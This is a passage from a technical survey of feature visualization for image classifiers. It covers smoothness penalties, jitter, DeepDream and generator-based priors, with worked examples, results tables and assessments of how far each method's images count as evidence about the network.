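Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled each term to be around 1 for a reasonable image. For total variation, they divided each difference between neighboring pixels by its typical size, $B/6.5$, or about 12. The same settings then worked for different networks, except for $C$, which had to change. They used $C = 1$ throughout for activation maximization, but for inverting AlexNet they lowered it from 300 in the early layers to 1 in the deepest.

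The 2014 experiments show why depth matters. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the codes of 100 validation photographs with three strengths of the smoothness penalty. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the typical distance between the codes of two different photographs:

| Penalty strength | First convolutional layer | Third | Fifth | Class logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 5.3 |
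| 5 | 20.2 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 40.8 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 8.5 |

In the first layer, the strongest penalty quadrupled the error, because that layer keeps nearly all of the photograph's fine detail and the penalty removes it. At the logits, raising the penalty a hundredfold added only about three percentage points to the error. So there were smooth images with almost the right logits, and the penalty mostly determined which of these nearly equivalent images the method produced. This is the best argument for strong regularization in deep layers. The weakest penalty still gave the lowest error there, so Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the strengths partly by eye.

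In 2016 they tested readability on 13 people who did not know this line of research. The images were inversions of 25 photographs from four AlexNet layers, made with no regularization, weak regularization ($C = 100$) or strong regularization ($C = 1$). Each person saw two versions at a time and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularization was always better than none, and for very deep layers people strongly favored strong regularization. The study supports the claim that smoothness makes pictures readable. It did not test whether people understood the layer correctly, and it did not include activation maximization.

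Activation maximization with the same settings produced fragmented and scrambled images for classes such as "black swan" and "tree frog", though parts of the object or whole instances were easy to identify. Mahendran and Vedaldi took this as a sign that the networks tolerate hidden parts and changes of pose. Units in the middle layers produced complex patterns that were hard to name. Mahendran and Vedaldi deliberately showed the first channels of each layer rather than picking the clearest ones.

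A simple prior also makes it easier to tell whether something in the picture came from the prior or the network. Some inversions from deep layers contained large green areas. The penalties treat all three color channels alike and only encourage smoothness and moderate brightness, so Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the green probably came from the networks.

### Alternating gradient steps with regularizing steps

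Yosinski and colleagues made the prior an operation on the image instead of a term in the objective. Each iteration takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ and then replaces the image with a slightly more regular version of it:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

This form is more flexible because $r$ can be any operation, including one that does not correspond to the gradient of a penalty. They tried four:

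- L2 decay multiplies every pixel value by $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is a small constant, to keep a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. Blurring is relatively slow, so they did it only every few steps. Several narrow blurs have the same effect as one wide blur.
- Clipping by norm sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, up to a chosen percentile.
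- Clipping by contribution sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation.

Even with decay and blur, the background slowly fills with faint patterns, because almost every pixel has some gradient and can add a little to the activation. The two kinds of clipping keep the background blank unless it is needed to activate the unit. Measuring every pixel's contribution exactly would mean setting each pixel to zero in turn and rerunning the network, which takes 51,529 runs for one 227 × 227 image. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimated the contributions from a single gradient, by multiplying each of a pixel's three color values by its gradient, adding the products and ignoring the sign.

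Each operation helped to some extent alone, but too much decay made the search fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to interpret. To find good combinations, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random settings, looked at the results and kept four that complemented each other:

| Decay $\theta$ | Blur width in pixels | Steps between blurs | Clipped by norm | Clipped by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
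| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | none |
| 0.3 | none | – | 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | none | 90% |

For the "gorilla" class, the first setting produced a sparse set of important regions. The second, which has no blur, produced high-frequency patterns. The third gave smoother, lower-frequency images, and Yosinski and colleagues considered it the best single choice. This setting uses no clipping and hardly any decay, so most of the improvement in their best images came from the blur. They still recommended looking at all four versions, since a feature that appears under several priors is less likely to be a product of any one of them.

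Yosinski and colleagues reported that people could guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case. But they had picked the settings for their recognizable results and then selected interpretable images for display, which weakens this evidence. They also inferred that training on labels teaches a network more than a few telltale details, so that it may learn a jaguar's four legs to some extent, as well as its spots. They suggested that earlier attempts may have failed simply because the priors were too weak. Some of the images do support the inference about what networks learn. The class images for beetles, for example, had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, which a blur one pixel wide cannot create.

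### Blurring as a penalty on high frequencies

Blurring and the quadratic penalty are closely related. *Feature Visualization* notes that blurring the image at each step is equivalent to an L2 penalty that weights each frequency differently. To see this, treat a row of pixels as a sum of waves, and let $\hat{x}_f$ be the strength of the wave with $f$ cycles per pixel. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ leaves each wave in place and weakens it:

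$$\hat{x}_f \leftarrow e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}\,\hat{x}_f$$

Now take the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f \lambda_f \hat{x}_f^2$, in which each frequency has its own weight $\lambda_f$. One downhill step of size 1 gives

$$\hat{x}_f \leftarrow (1 - \lambda_f)\,\hat{x}_f$$

The two updates are the same if $\lambda_f = 1 - e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$, a weight that rises with frequency. L2 decay, by contrast, has the same weight $\theta$ at every frequency. For total variation with an exponent of 2, the weight is proportional to $\sin^2(\pi f)$, so it also rises with frequency:

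| Length of one wave in pixels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by one blur of width 1 | 99% | 71% | 27% | 7% | 2% |
| Quadratic penalty, relative to the shortest wave | 100% | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1% |

These differences build up over a search. If the gradient contributed equally to all frequencies at every step, repeated blurring would leave the 16-pixel wave about 30 times as strong as the 4-pixel wave. The balance between coarse and fine detail in the final image therefore depends heavily on the prior and is poor evidence of which frequencies the unit prefers.

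### Real edges and the bilateral filter

The main objection, which *Feature Visualization* raises against the whole family of frequency penalties, is that they suppress sharp edges along with static. This follows from the same calculation, because a sharp edge is a sum of waves that includes high frequencies, and neither a blur nor a quadratic penalty can distinguish those waves from static. For example, a blur that averages three neighboring pixels with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns a long run of alternating 0s and 10s into a uniform 5, as intended, but it also turns the step 0, 0, 10, 10 into 0, 2.5, 7.5, 10.

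A bilateral filter is a blur designed to preserve edges. It averages each pixel with its neighbors, but gives a neighbor less weight the more its brightness differs. In a simplified version that ignores neighbors differing by more than 2, the step 0, 0, 10, 10 stays unchanged, while faint noise such as 4, 5, 4, 5 becomes a uniform 4.5. Mike Tyka used the filter to visualize GoogLeNet classes such as "tarantula", "pelican" and "artichoke" in the blog post *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016). Tyka credited Audun Øygard and Kyle McDonald with some of the first uses of blurs as regularizers for class images.

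The filter only partly resolves the objection. It distinguishes edges from noise by contrast, so it would also leave strong stripes of 0 and 10 untouched and would smooth away a faint but real edge. It works best if it removes static at every step, before the static becomes strong. Tyka's post contains example images but no measurements or comparison with an ordinary blur. According to *Feature Visualization*, Tyka also shifted the image randomly between steps, a technique called jitter. *Feature Visualization* says that the filter improves results "slightly", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

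In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) kept edges sharp in two other ways. First, they used true total variation, with an exponent of 1. After each gradient step on a CaffeNet unit, they ran a separate 100-iteration procedure to find an image close to the current one with low total variation. The edges stayed sharper than with a Gaussian blur, and adding jitter brought no visible improvement. Second, they used an ordinary blur with jitter and gradually shrank the blur's radius, which they judged by eye to work just as well.

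The shrinking blur considerably weakens the objection. If there is little blurring at the end, the finished image can contain any edge that raises the unit's activation. The blur then mainly guides the early search toward a peak with more large-scale structure, and it no longer builds in an assumption about how the final image should look. Øygard's related technique, which blurs the gradient instead of the image, also lets fine detail build up when successive gradients keep reinforcing it.

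The right amount of smoothing may also depend on what the investigator is visualizing. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied these penalties to one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, optimizing the compressed version of the image that the generator works on. A mild total variation penalty improved the images for the layer's ordinary channels. It harmed the images for features from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits the layer's activations into more specific features, so they set the penalty to zero for those. They tuned the settings by eye on 30 channels and 30 features, which is too small a sample to establish a general rule.

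### Repeated fragments and unnatural colors

Images made with the earlier priors had sharper edges, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune observed that they still had unnatural colors and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. They attributed the repetition to the gradient, which both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones elsewhere. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels cannot favor the first change over the second, because two well-drawn heads can be just as smooth as one.

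They found that very heavy smoothing tended to produce one blurry object in the center, which partly solved the problem of duplicate objects. Their search starts with heavy smoothing, then reduces the smoothing and the step size over three phases of 150 iterations each, while enlarging the image and keeping the changes near its center. Two short final phases sharpen the result. A "milk can" image made this way showed a single can, and images for other classes had far fewer duplicates, although the method does not guarantee a single object. The images are coherent partly because the method assumes that photographs show one object in the middle. That is often true of ImageNet, but the assumption does not come from the network's response.

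Nguyen and colleagues conclude in their 2019 survey that hand-designed priors of this kind match only the local statistics of photographs. More recent methods usually combine them with other techniques. *SALVE* (2025) combines an L2 penalty and total variation with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use the same two penalties only to remove leftover noise, and use the activations that real images produce to determine the image's content.

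## DeepDream and random shifts of the image

Smoothness penalties restrict how the image may look, while jitter favors patterns that still activate the unit when the image moves by a few pixels. It does this by shifting the image at random before each step of the search. A pattern that the unit really detects should survive such shifts, because an object in a photograph can land anywhere on the network's grid of strides and pooling blocks. A pattern that works at only one exact position explains little about how the unit responds to photographs. Unlike a blur, jitter does not rely on neighboring pixels being alike.

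In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented images of classes and a way of exaggerating whatever a network detects in a photograph. Two weeks later they released code for the second method with another post, *DeepDream* (2015), and the method became known by that name. The code includes jitter, which the first post does not mention.

### Class images and the dumbbells

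For the class images, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and gradually changed it to fit a class such as "banana". This did not work very well until they required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighboring pixels. They were surprised that a network trained only to tell images apart contained so much of the information needed to generate them.

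*Feature Visualization* reports that the 2015 work also explored Gaussian mixture models as priors for classes. A mixture model describes data as several overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread. A model fitted to small patches of photographs, for example, might have one cluster for flat patches and others for edges at different angles. The search would then favor images whose patches fall near some cluster. Because edges have their own clusters, this prior can tolerate strong edges that a quadratic smoothness penalty would blur.

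The well-known images for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, each with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from its usual surroundings, and suggested that it might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They thought visualization could help correct such faults in training.

The arms almost certainly came from the network, since neither a smoothness rule nor a simple mixture model is likely to produce them. The picture is therefore good evidence that arms raised the "dumbbell" score. It is weaker evidence about how often arms appeared in the training photographs, which the post does not examine. Counting the training photographs that contain arms would test this. The picture also does not show whether the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor, because a search for the highest score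 adds any feature that raises it, even one that isn't needed for recognition. Running the network on photographs of bare dumbbells would test that.

### The whole-layer objective

DeepDream usually starts from a photograph and does not aim at a particular class or unit. The investigator picks a layer, and the search increases the sum of the squares of all its activations:

$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i(x)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = \sum_i a_i \,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}$$

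The factor of ½ only simplifies the gradient. The total gradient weights each unit's gradient by its current activation, so units that already respond strongly to the photograph have the most influence on how it changes, and units that a ReLU has set to zero have none.

Suppose a cloud in a photograph gives a "bird" unit an activation of 2 and a "tower" unit an activation of 0.5, and that both units are linear, with non-overlapping filters of length 1. With a step size of 0.5, one step on the squared objective raises the activations to 3 and 0.75. One step on the plain sum of the activations would raise them to 2.5 and 1. After ten steps, the bird unit would still be four times as active as the tower unit under the squared objective, but only about 1.3 times as active under the plain sum. Squaring preserves the photograph's initial bias toward birds, and the gap between the two activations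 widens with each step.

Mordvintsev and colleagues summarized the rule as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike, which strengthens the network's response to birds on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears.

Mahendran and Vedaldi built a close relative of DeepDream, which they called caricaturization. It also starts from a photograph $x_0$, but it maximizes

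$$\sum_i \max\big(0, a_i(x_0)\big)\, a_i(x)$$

so the weights stay fixed at the photograph's original activations. A unit that was silent at the start never gains any weight, whereas in DeepDream a unit that becomes active during the search begins to steer it. When they applied caricaturization to a photograph of a red fox, using a VGG network, the first layers merely saturated the colors. The second convolutional layer brought out long lines, the fourth round shapes and the fifth the fox's head. The fully connected layers added several more fox heads in the background. Units in those layers cover the whole image, so an extra head anywhere can raise their activations.

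### The released program

Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer in Google's Zurich office, wrote the first version during a sleepless night in May 2015, as Miller recounts in *DeepDream*, an article on the method's origins. The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses GoogLeNet and works as follows:

1. The program makes three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before. For the notebook's example, a picture of the sky 1,024 pixels wide, the copies are about 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide.
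2. It takes the smallest copy and shifts it by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction. Pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
3. It runs the network up to the chosen layer, computes the gradient and changes the image. It scales the step so that pixel values change by an average of 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. Then it undoes the shift.
4. After ten such steps, it subtracts the unaltered copy from the result. What remains is the detail that the search has added.
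5. It enlarges this detail by a factor of 1.4, adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph, and repeats the procedure from the second step until it reaches full size.

The notebook calls the four sizes octaves. They matter because a unit's receptive field has a fixed width in pixels. A feature 200 pixels wide covers more than half the width of the smallest copy but only a fifth of the full picture. By the end, anything drawn on the smallest copy is 2.7 times its original width, and later octaves have added finer features on top. Carrying over only the added detail keeps the photograph sharp, whereas enlarging the whole altered copy would blur it.

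The program takes only forty gradient steps and uses no blur or total variation penalty. To avoid static, it relies on the starting photograph, the octaves, jitter and a limit that keeps pixel values within the normal range. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* suggests that artifacts partly cancel because DeepDream optimizes many features at once, at many positions and scales. Enlarging the detail from a small copy for use in the next also helps, because it makes one-pixel static coarser and softer.

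### Lower and higher layers

The choice of layer largely determines what appears. Lower layers fill the picture with strokes and simple ornaments, because their units respond to edges and their orientations. In the notebook, one of GoogLeNet's earlier layers, 3b, gives the sky an impressionist texture, while the default layer, 4c, produces more complex forms. Even higher layers tend to produce whole objects. Mordvintsev and colleagues turned clouds into hybrids that they named "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish".

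The photograph also influences the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees became buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. This is expected, because the squared objective strengthens responses the photograph already causes.

The training data limited which objects could appear. Mordvintsev and colleagues said that animals appeared because their network had been trained mostly on images of animals, and a network trained on photographs of places produced buildings instead. In Miller's account, the first test image was a cat, which acquired canine features and extra sets of eyes on its head and haunches. Miller links the canine features to ImageNet's 118 dog breeds, which make up about 12% of its 1,000 categories. Audun Øygard's *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) found a similar proportion in VGG-S, another network trained on ImageNet. Øygard made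 images for the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer and judged by eye that around 50 showed features of dogs, while only one clearly showed features of a cat.

Øygard's images also help to explain the strange creatures called "puppyslugs". Some appeared in images made for single units in GoogLeNet's layer 4c, starting from random pixels and using a gradually shrinking blur, so puppyslugs do not require a photograph or a whole-layer objective. The same technique gave less psychedelic results on VGG-S, which has only five convolutional layers. Øygard tentatively suggested that each layer discards details such as pose, which the search then has to fill in, and that choices that suit one layer may not suit another, with the mismatches adding up in deeper networks. Øygard did not test this, and the two networks differ in more than depth.

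The notebook also includes a loop that enlarges each finished image by about 5% and feeds it back into the program. After 100 rounds, the frame covers a patch of the original sky only six pixels wide, so nearly everything visible comes from the search. Some patterns recur more often than others, and the notebook compares them to "basins of attraction", regions from which a search always ends up in the same place.

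A user can vary the output by supplying a second photograph as a guide. For each position in the image, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations have the largest dot product with the image's, and pushes the image toward those activations. Using a picture of flowers as the guide, for example, changes what appears in the sky without retraining the network. How often a pattern appears in DeepDream images therefore depends on the objective as well as on what the network has learned.

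### Jitter as an average over shifts

Mahendran and Vedaldi gave jitter a precise form. They kept their penalties on brightness and variation and replaced the loss $\ell$ with its average over random shifts:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; R_{\text{range}}(x) + R_{\text{TV}}(x) + C\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\ell(\text{jitter}(x;\tau))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a pair of whole numbers, the horizontal and vertical shifts, each drawn uniformly from 0 to $T-1$. Computing the whole average at every step would be slow, so the search uses one new random shift per step. Over many steps, the gradients approximate the gradient of the average.

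A row of eight pixels shows why noise aligned with the stride does poorly under this objective. Suppose a unit adds up pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, as a network with a stride of 2 might, and the image has a fixed norm of 2:

| Image | Activation, no shift | Activation, shifted by one pixel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comb: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Flat: 0.71 at every pixel | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

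At a fixed position, the best image is the comb, because brightening the skipped pixels would waste part of the norm. On average over the two shifts, the flat image is better. Jitter also spreads the gradient equally over all pixels, when it would otherwise reach only every second one, and this averaging cancels the checkerboard gradients caused by uneven kernel coverage. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe jitter as compensating for the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers by interpolating between pixels during backpropagation.

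They set $T$ to about a quarter of the distance between neighboring units in the layer. For AlexNet's class outputs, which have an effective stride of 32 pixels, this allows shifts of 0 to 7 pixels. These shifts average out patterns that repeat every 4 or 8 pixels (the strides of the first convolution and first pooling layer), but not patterns that repeat every 16 or 32. DeepDream's shifts of up to 32 pixels either way cover every alignment with layer 4c, whose units are 16 pixels apart.

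It makes sense to keep shifts small for single units near the input. If a unit is linear, averaging its response over shifts is the same as blurring its filter. For example, the row filter −1, 2, −1 detects a line one pixel wide. Averaging over shifts of 0 and 1 turns it into −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, and the best image then contains a line two pixels wide. Mahendran and Vedaldi's rule avoids this by allowing no shift in layers whose units are at most 4 pixels apart. The problem is also smaller for whole channels, because a pattern that moves away from one unit moves toward another with the same filter.

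Mahendran and Vedaldi maximized AlexNet's "tree frog" output with and without jitter, and the image made with jitter had larger and crisper structures. They reported that jitter generally made images crisper, particularly in activation maximization. For code inversion, they switched jitter off at the end and ran another 50 steps with a tenth of the step size, which slightly reduced the error.

Shifts reduced the artifacts in the DeepDream comparison in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, but that comparison, like the tree frog one, relies on a few pictures judged by eye. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune saw no improvement when they added jitter to a search that already used strict total variation, so the benefit of jitter probably depends on how much static the other priors have removed.

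Jitter also does not remove all static. If a channel detects a fine pattern equally well at every alignment, the optimization will keep producing that pattern, whether it is a real texture or one of the faint but informative clues that Ilyas and colleagues studied. This makes jitter better than smoothness penalties for showing accurately what the channel detects, but worse for producing a picture that people can recognize. A high average activation across shifts also does not guarantee a strong response at every shift, because very high activations at a few alignments can make up for low ones at others.

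### Small rotations and changes of scale

*Feature Visualization* extends the principle and calls it transformation robustness. The search should find images that still activate the target strongly after slight changes, so the image is, for example, randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled before each step. The paper's own images were made with rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, along with other transformations.

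Scaling and rotation disturb patterns that a shift preserves. Jitter moves every pixel by the same amount, so a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels still repeats every 16 pixels. Enlarging the image by 5% stretches each repeat to 16.8 pixels, so after 20 repeats the pattern is off by 16 pixels, a whole stride. Rotating the image by 5° has little effect near the center but moves a pixel 100 pixels away by almost 9. Both operations usually move pixels to positions between those of the original grid, so the computer has to interpolate, which also softens the finest detail.

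According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a more general regularizer for high frequencies. The benefit of adding that regularizer is consistent with jitter being limited on its own, as is Engstrom and colleagues' finding that random shifts and rotations did not make a standard network's images as readable as a robust network's.

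Larger transformations would make the assumption less safe. A unit that responds only to vertical lines should stop responding when the image is rotated far enough, and a search that required it to keep responding would misrepresent it. Jitter quickly became standard. *Feature Visualization* lists it in Øygard's work on gradient blurring and in Mordvintsev's 2016 method of normalizing the gradient's frequencies.

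### DeepDream as evidence and as art

Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed only that DeepDream gives a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features are. The pictures support that claim well, since using a different layer with the same photograph and procedure produces animals instead of ornaments. They also support the claim that training data shape a network's features, because networks trained on animals produced very different pictures from those trained on places.

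DeepDream images are poor evidence about individual units. The objective combines thousands of activations, so an eye in a cloud could come from any number of them. Starting from noise removes the photograph's influence, but the octaves and repeated zooming still shape the image, so Mordvintsev and colleagues went too far in describing the result as purely the product of the network. Miller, for instance, connects the fractal look of the early pictures, with large and small creatures side by side, to the use of several scales.

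These weaknesses hardly matter in art. The code release invited users to choose the layer, the number of iterations and the amount of zoom, and to share their images. An artist can sensibly choose settings that give an attractive result, but doing so biases the image as a description of the network. The artistic and descriptive uses overlapped from the beginning. At a San Francisco show in February 2016, Tyka exhibited three large class images made with the bilateral filter, as *Class visualization with bilateral filters* announced.

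KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, counted 2,324 comments on the original post, ranging from contemplative to alarmed. The 2016 show included an auction of 29 works, with prices reaching $8,000, according to Brueck (2016) in Fortune. The digital art site Artnome (2018) thought the style soon became so common that it turned into kitsch, but that DeepDream deserved to last longer.

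## Priors learned from real images

Penalties and random shifts capture only a few of the regularities of photographs. Nobody has fully specified the rest, so several groups trained models to learn them from data. The resulting pictures are much easier to recognize, but some of what they show may come from the training photographs rather than the network under study.

### A database of patches

Color was the first problem that led researchers to real images. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015), Wei, Zhou and colleagues shuffled a photograph's red, green and blue channels and started Mahendran and Vedaldi's code inversion from the shuffled versions. The six resulting images had garish, quite different colors, yet their codes in AlexNet's last pooling layer differed from the photograph's by less than 1%. The network hardly constrained the overall color, and a smoothness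 penalty that treats the three channels alike cannot distinguish between the six images.

Their patch prior adds a third term to the usual penalties on size and on differences between neighboring pixels:

$$R(x) = \alpha\|x\|^2 + \beta\|\nabla x\|^2 + \gamma\sum_p \|\tilde{x}_p - \tilde{d}_p\|^2$$

Here $x_p$ is a small patch of the image and $d_p$ is the most similar patch in a database of patches from real images. The tildes indicate that both patches have been normalized for average brightness and contrast. Without this normalization, an unfinished image would match the wrong patches because it lacks low frequencies. The search alternates between finding the nearest patches and moving the image toward them.

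On 100 ImageNet photographs, the patch prior reduced the pixel error of code inversion from 0.51 to 0.32. Starting the old search from database patches, without the new penalty, reduced it to 0.45, so the better starting point accounts for about a third of the gain. For class images, Wei and colleagues filled the database with patches from photographs of the same class. The resulting images looked more natural, but they are weaker evidence about the network because the fur in a "terrier" image could have come straight from the database.

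### Networks that turn codes into images

A network can also learn to invert codes directly. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, computed the codes $\phi$ of the ImageNet training photographs and trained a second network $f$ to predict each photograph $x$ from its code. Training minimized the squared pixel error, for which the best possible answer is an average:

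$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - f(\phi)\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\phi) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi]$$

If two equally common photographs have the same code, and one contains the pixel values 0, 0, 10, 10 where the other has 0, 10, 10, 10, the best prediction is their average, 0, 5, 10, 10. This blurred edge appears in neither photograph. The amount of blur therefore shows how much of the image the code does not determine. Reconstructions from AlexNet's last layers were blurry but kept the colors and rough positions of objects, which Mahendran and Vedaldi's sharper inversions had lost.

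The inversion network needs no handwritten prior because it learns one during training. The clearest example is Dosovitskiy and Brox's inversion of HOG, an older, hand-designed description of edge directions, which they computed from grayscale images. The reconstructions were in color although the HOG code contained no color information, so the network supplied the colors from its training. It often colored sky, grass and trees correctly, but sometimes got other objects wrong.

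They also tried switching on a single class output, setting the others to zero and decoding the result. The decoded image looked roughly like an average of the class's photographs and was interpretable for only some classes.

To get rid of the blur, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, changed what counts as an error. Pixel error is a poor guide to resemblance. A uniform gray image is only half as far from a pattern of black and white stripes as the same pattern shifted by one stripe. Their generator minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

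- The feature loss compares the activations that the generated image and the original produce in a fixed network.
- The adversarial loss is high when a discriminator, trained at the same time, can tell the generated image from a real one.
- The pixel loss is the old squared error.

Removing any of the three losses made the results worse. With the pixel loss alone, the images were blurry. Without the feature loss, they were sharp but showed objects that were not in the photograph, and without the adversarial loss, they were very noisy. The pixel loss mattered least, but leaving it out caused artifacts at the borders and made training less stable.

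### Searching the generator's input

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, turned this generator into a prior for activation maximization. The generator $G$ takes a code $y$ of 4,096 numbers, which stand for the activations of CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, and outputs an image. Both networks stay fixed, and the search changes only the code:

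$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \big( a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\| \big)$$

At each step, the generator produces an image, the network under study computes the unit's activation $a$, and backpropagation carries the gradient to the pixels and then through the generator to the code.

This last stage removes most of the static. For example, suppose a generator has one input $y$ and always outputs the row $y, y, -y, -y$, an edge whose contrast depends on $y$. Suppose also that the gradient at the pixels is the sum of strong static (5, −5, 5, −5) and a weak edge (1, 1, −1, −1), so a search over pixels would mostly follow the static. To find the gradient for $y$, the chain rule multiplies the pixel gradients by 1, 1, −1 and −1 and adds the products. The static contributes 5 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 0, and the edge contributes 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

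The choice of code also affects the quality of the images. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for four layers of CaffeNet. Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers produced coherent objects. The researchers suggest that each number in a convolutional code describes only a small region, so the search adjusts regions separately without determining whether the whole image shows one robin or four. A number in a fully connected code affects the whole image. They add that convolutional codes may also do worse because they contain far more numbers and are harder to optimize.

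A generator can still produce nonsense from a code unlike those it was trained on. The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.005$, discourages large codes. The search also clips each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, as measured on the codes of real photographs, which improved the images substantially. Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty's weight, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was, so their procedure selects images for appearance as well as activation.

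The generator, trained only on ImageNet, also worked well for an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of places. The images it produced for that network's hidden units agreed with labels that people had given to highlighted regions of real photographs. Sometimes the images added information, such as showing that a unit labeled as a television screen detector also responded to people on television. The generator rendered human and animal faces poorly. A search for the nearest training photographs, comparing both pixels and activations in eight layers of CaffeNet, found no sign that the generator had copied them. Neuroscientists later used images from similar generators to study living neurons.

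The images were worse for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, though both networks classify ImageNet more accurately. Image quality therefore depends partly on how closely the network being visualized resembles the one whose codes the generator learned to invert.

### Activation maximization as sampling

Searches with this generator kept producing the same composition. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every run produced a close-up of a flower or two on a green background, much like the nine training photographs that most activated the class unit. Random photographs of cardoons vary far more. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) tried to recover that variety and, in the process, gave activation maximization a probabilistic interpretation.

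Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural images and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that a classifier gives to class $c$. By Bayes' rule, the images of that class have the distribution

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. A standard way to draw samples from a distribution, the Langevin method, is to climb the gradient of its log-probability while adding a little random noise at each step. Applied to the equation above, it changes the image at each step by

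$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \epsilon_3 z$$

where $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image, $z$ is random noise with a variance of 1, and the three $\epsilon$ values set the strength of each term. The first term moves the image toward natural images in general, the second toward the class, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one picture.

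Earlier methods are special cases without noise. Setting $\epsilon_1$ to zero amounts to assuming that every image is equally probable, which leads to fooling images. L2 decay corresponds to a normal distribution centered on the average image. The gradient of its logarithm is proportional to $-x$, so the first term becomes $-\lambda x$, which shrinks every pixel. Blurs and jitter play a similar role, but less exactly, since some of them do not correspond to any $p(x)$ that can be written down. The derivation also supports using the logarithm of the softmax probability instead of the logit as the class term, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this worked well.

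To learn the first term, they used a denoising autoencoder, a network $R$ trained to remove random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ from its input. For small $\sigma$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

This is easy to check in one dimension. If $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient of the log density at $x = 2$ is −2. With noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the best denoiser divides its input by 1.01 and returns 1.980. The difference of −0.0198, divided by 0.01, is −1.98, which is close to the gradient. A denoiser corrects an image in the direction that makes it more probable.

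The method produced images that grew blurry and changed little over hundreds of steps when it was applied to pixels. Applying it to the generator's code with a separate seven-layer denoiser worked no better than searching without a learned prior on codes. The best version built the denoiser from networks already in use, with the generator turning a code into an image and CaffeNet's layers turning the image back into a code. With this prior, the search moved quickly between different compositions.

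Nguyen and colleagues compared their images with those from AC-GAN, a class-conditional generator that had previously produced the highest-resolution ImageNet images. A separate classifier recognized the intended class in 59.6% of their images, or 54.8% after they shrank the images to AC-GAN's size. It did so for 10.1% of AC-GAN's images and 76.1% of real photographs. Their images were no more diverse than AC-GAN's and much less diverse than photographs.

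For a hidden unit already known to detect faces, the method produced human faces, masks, dogs' faces and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. Each is a facet of the unit. The houses suggest that the unit mistakes such buildings for faces, which an investigator could check with real photographs.

The probabilistic interpretation holds only loosely in practice. The best version used noise of only $10^{-17}$, weighted the prior term at $10^{-5}$ and the class term at 1, and omitted the step that would correct the sampler's errors, so its images are not exact samples from $p(x \mid c)$. A learned prior also does not rule out fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some images scored highly for a caption but were unrecognizable.

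### What the generator contributes
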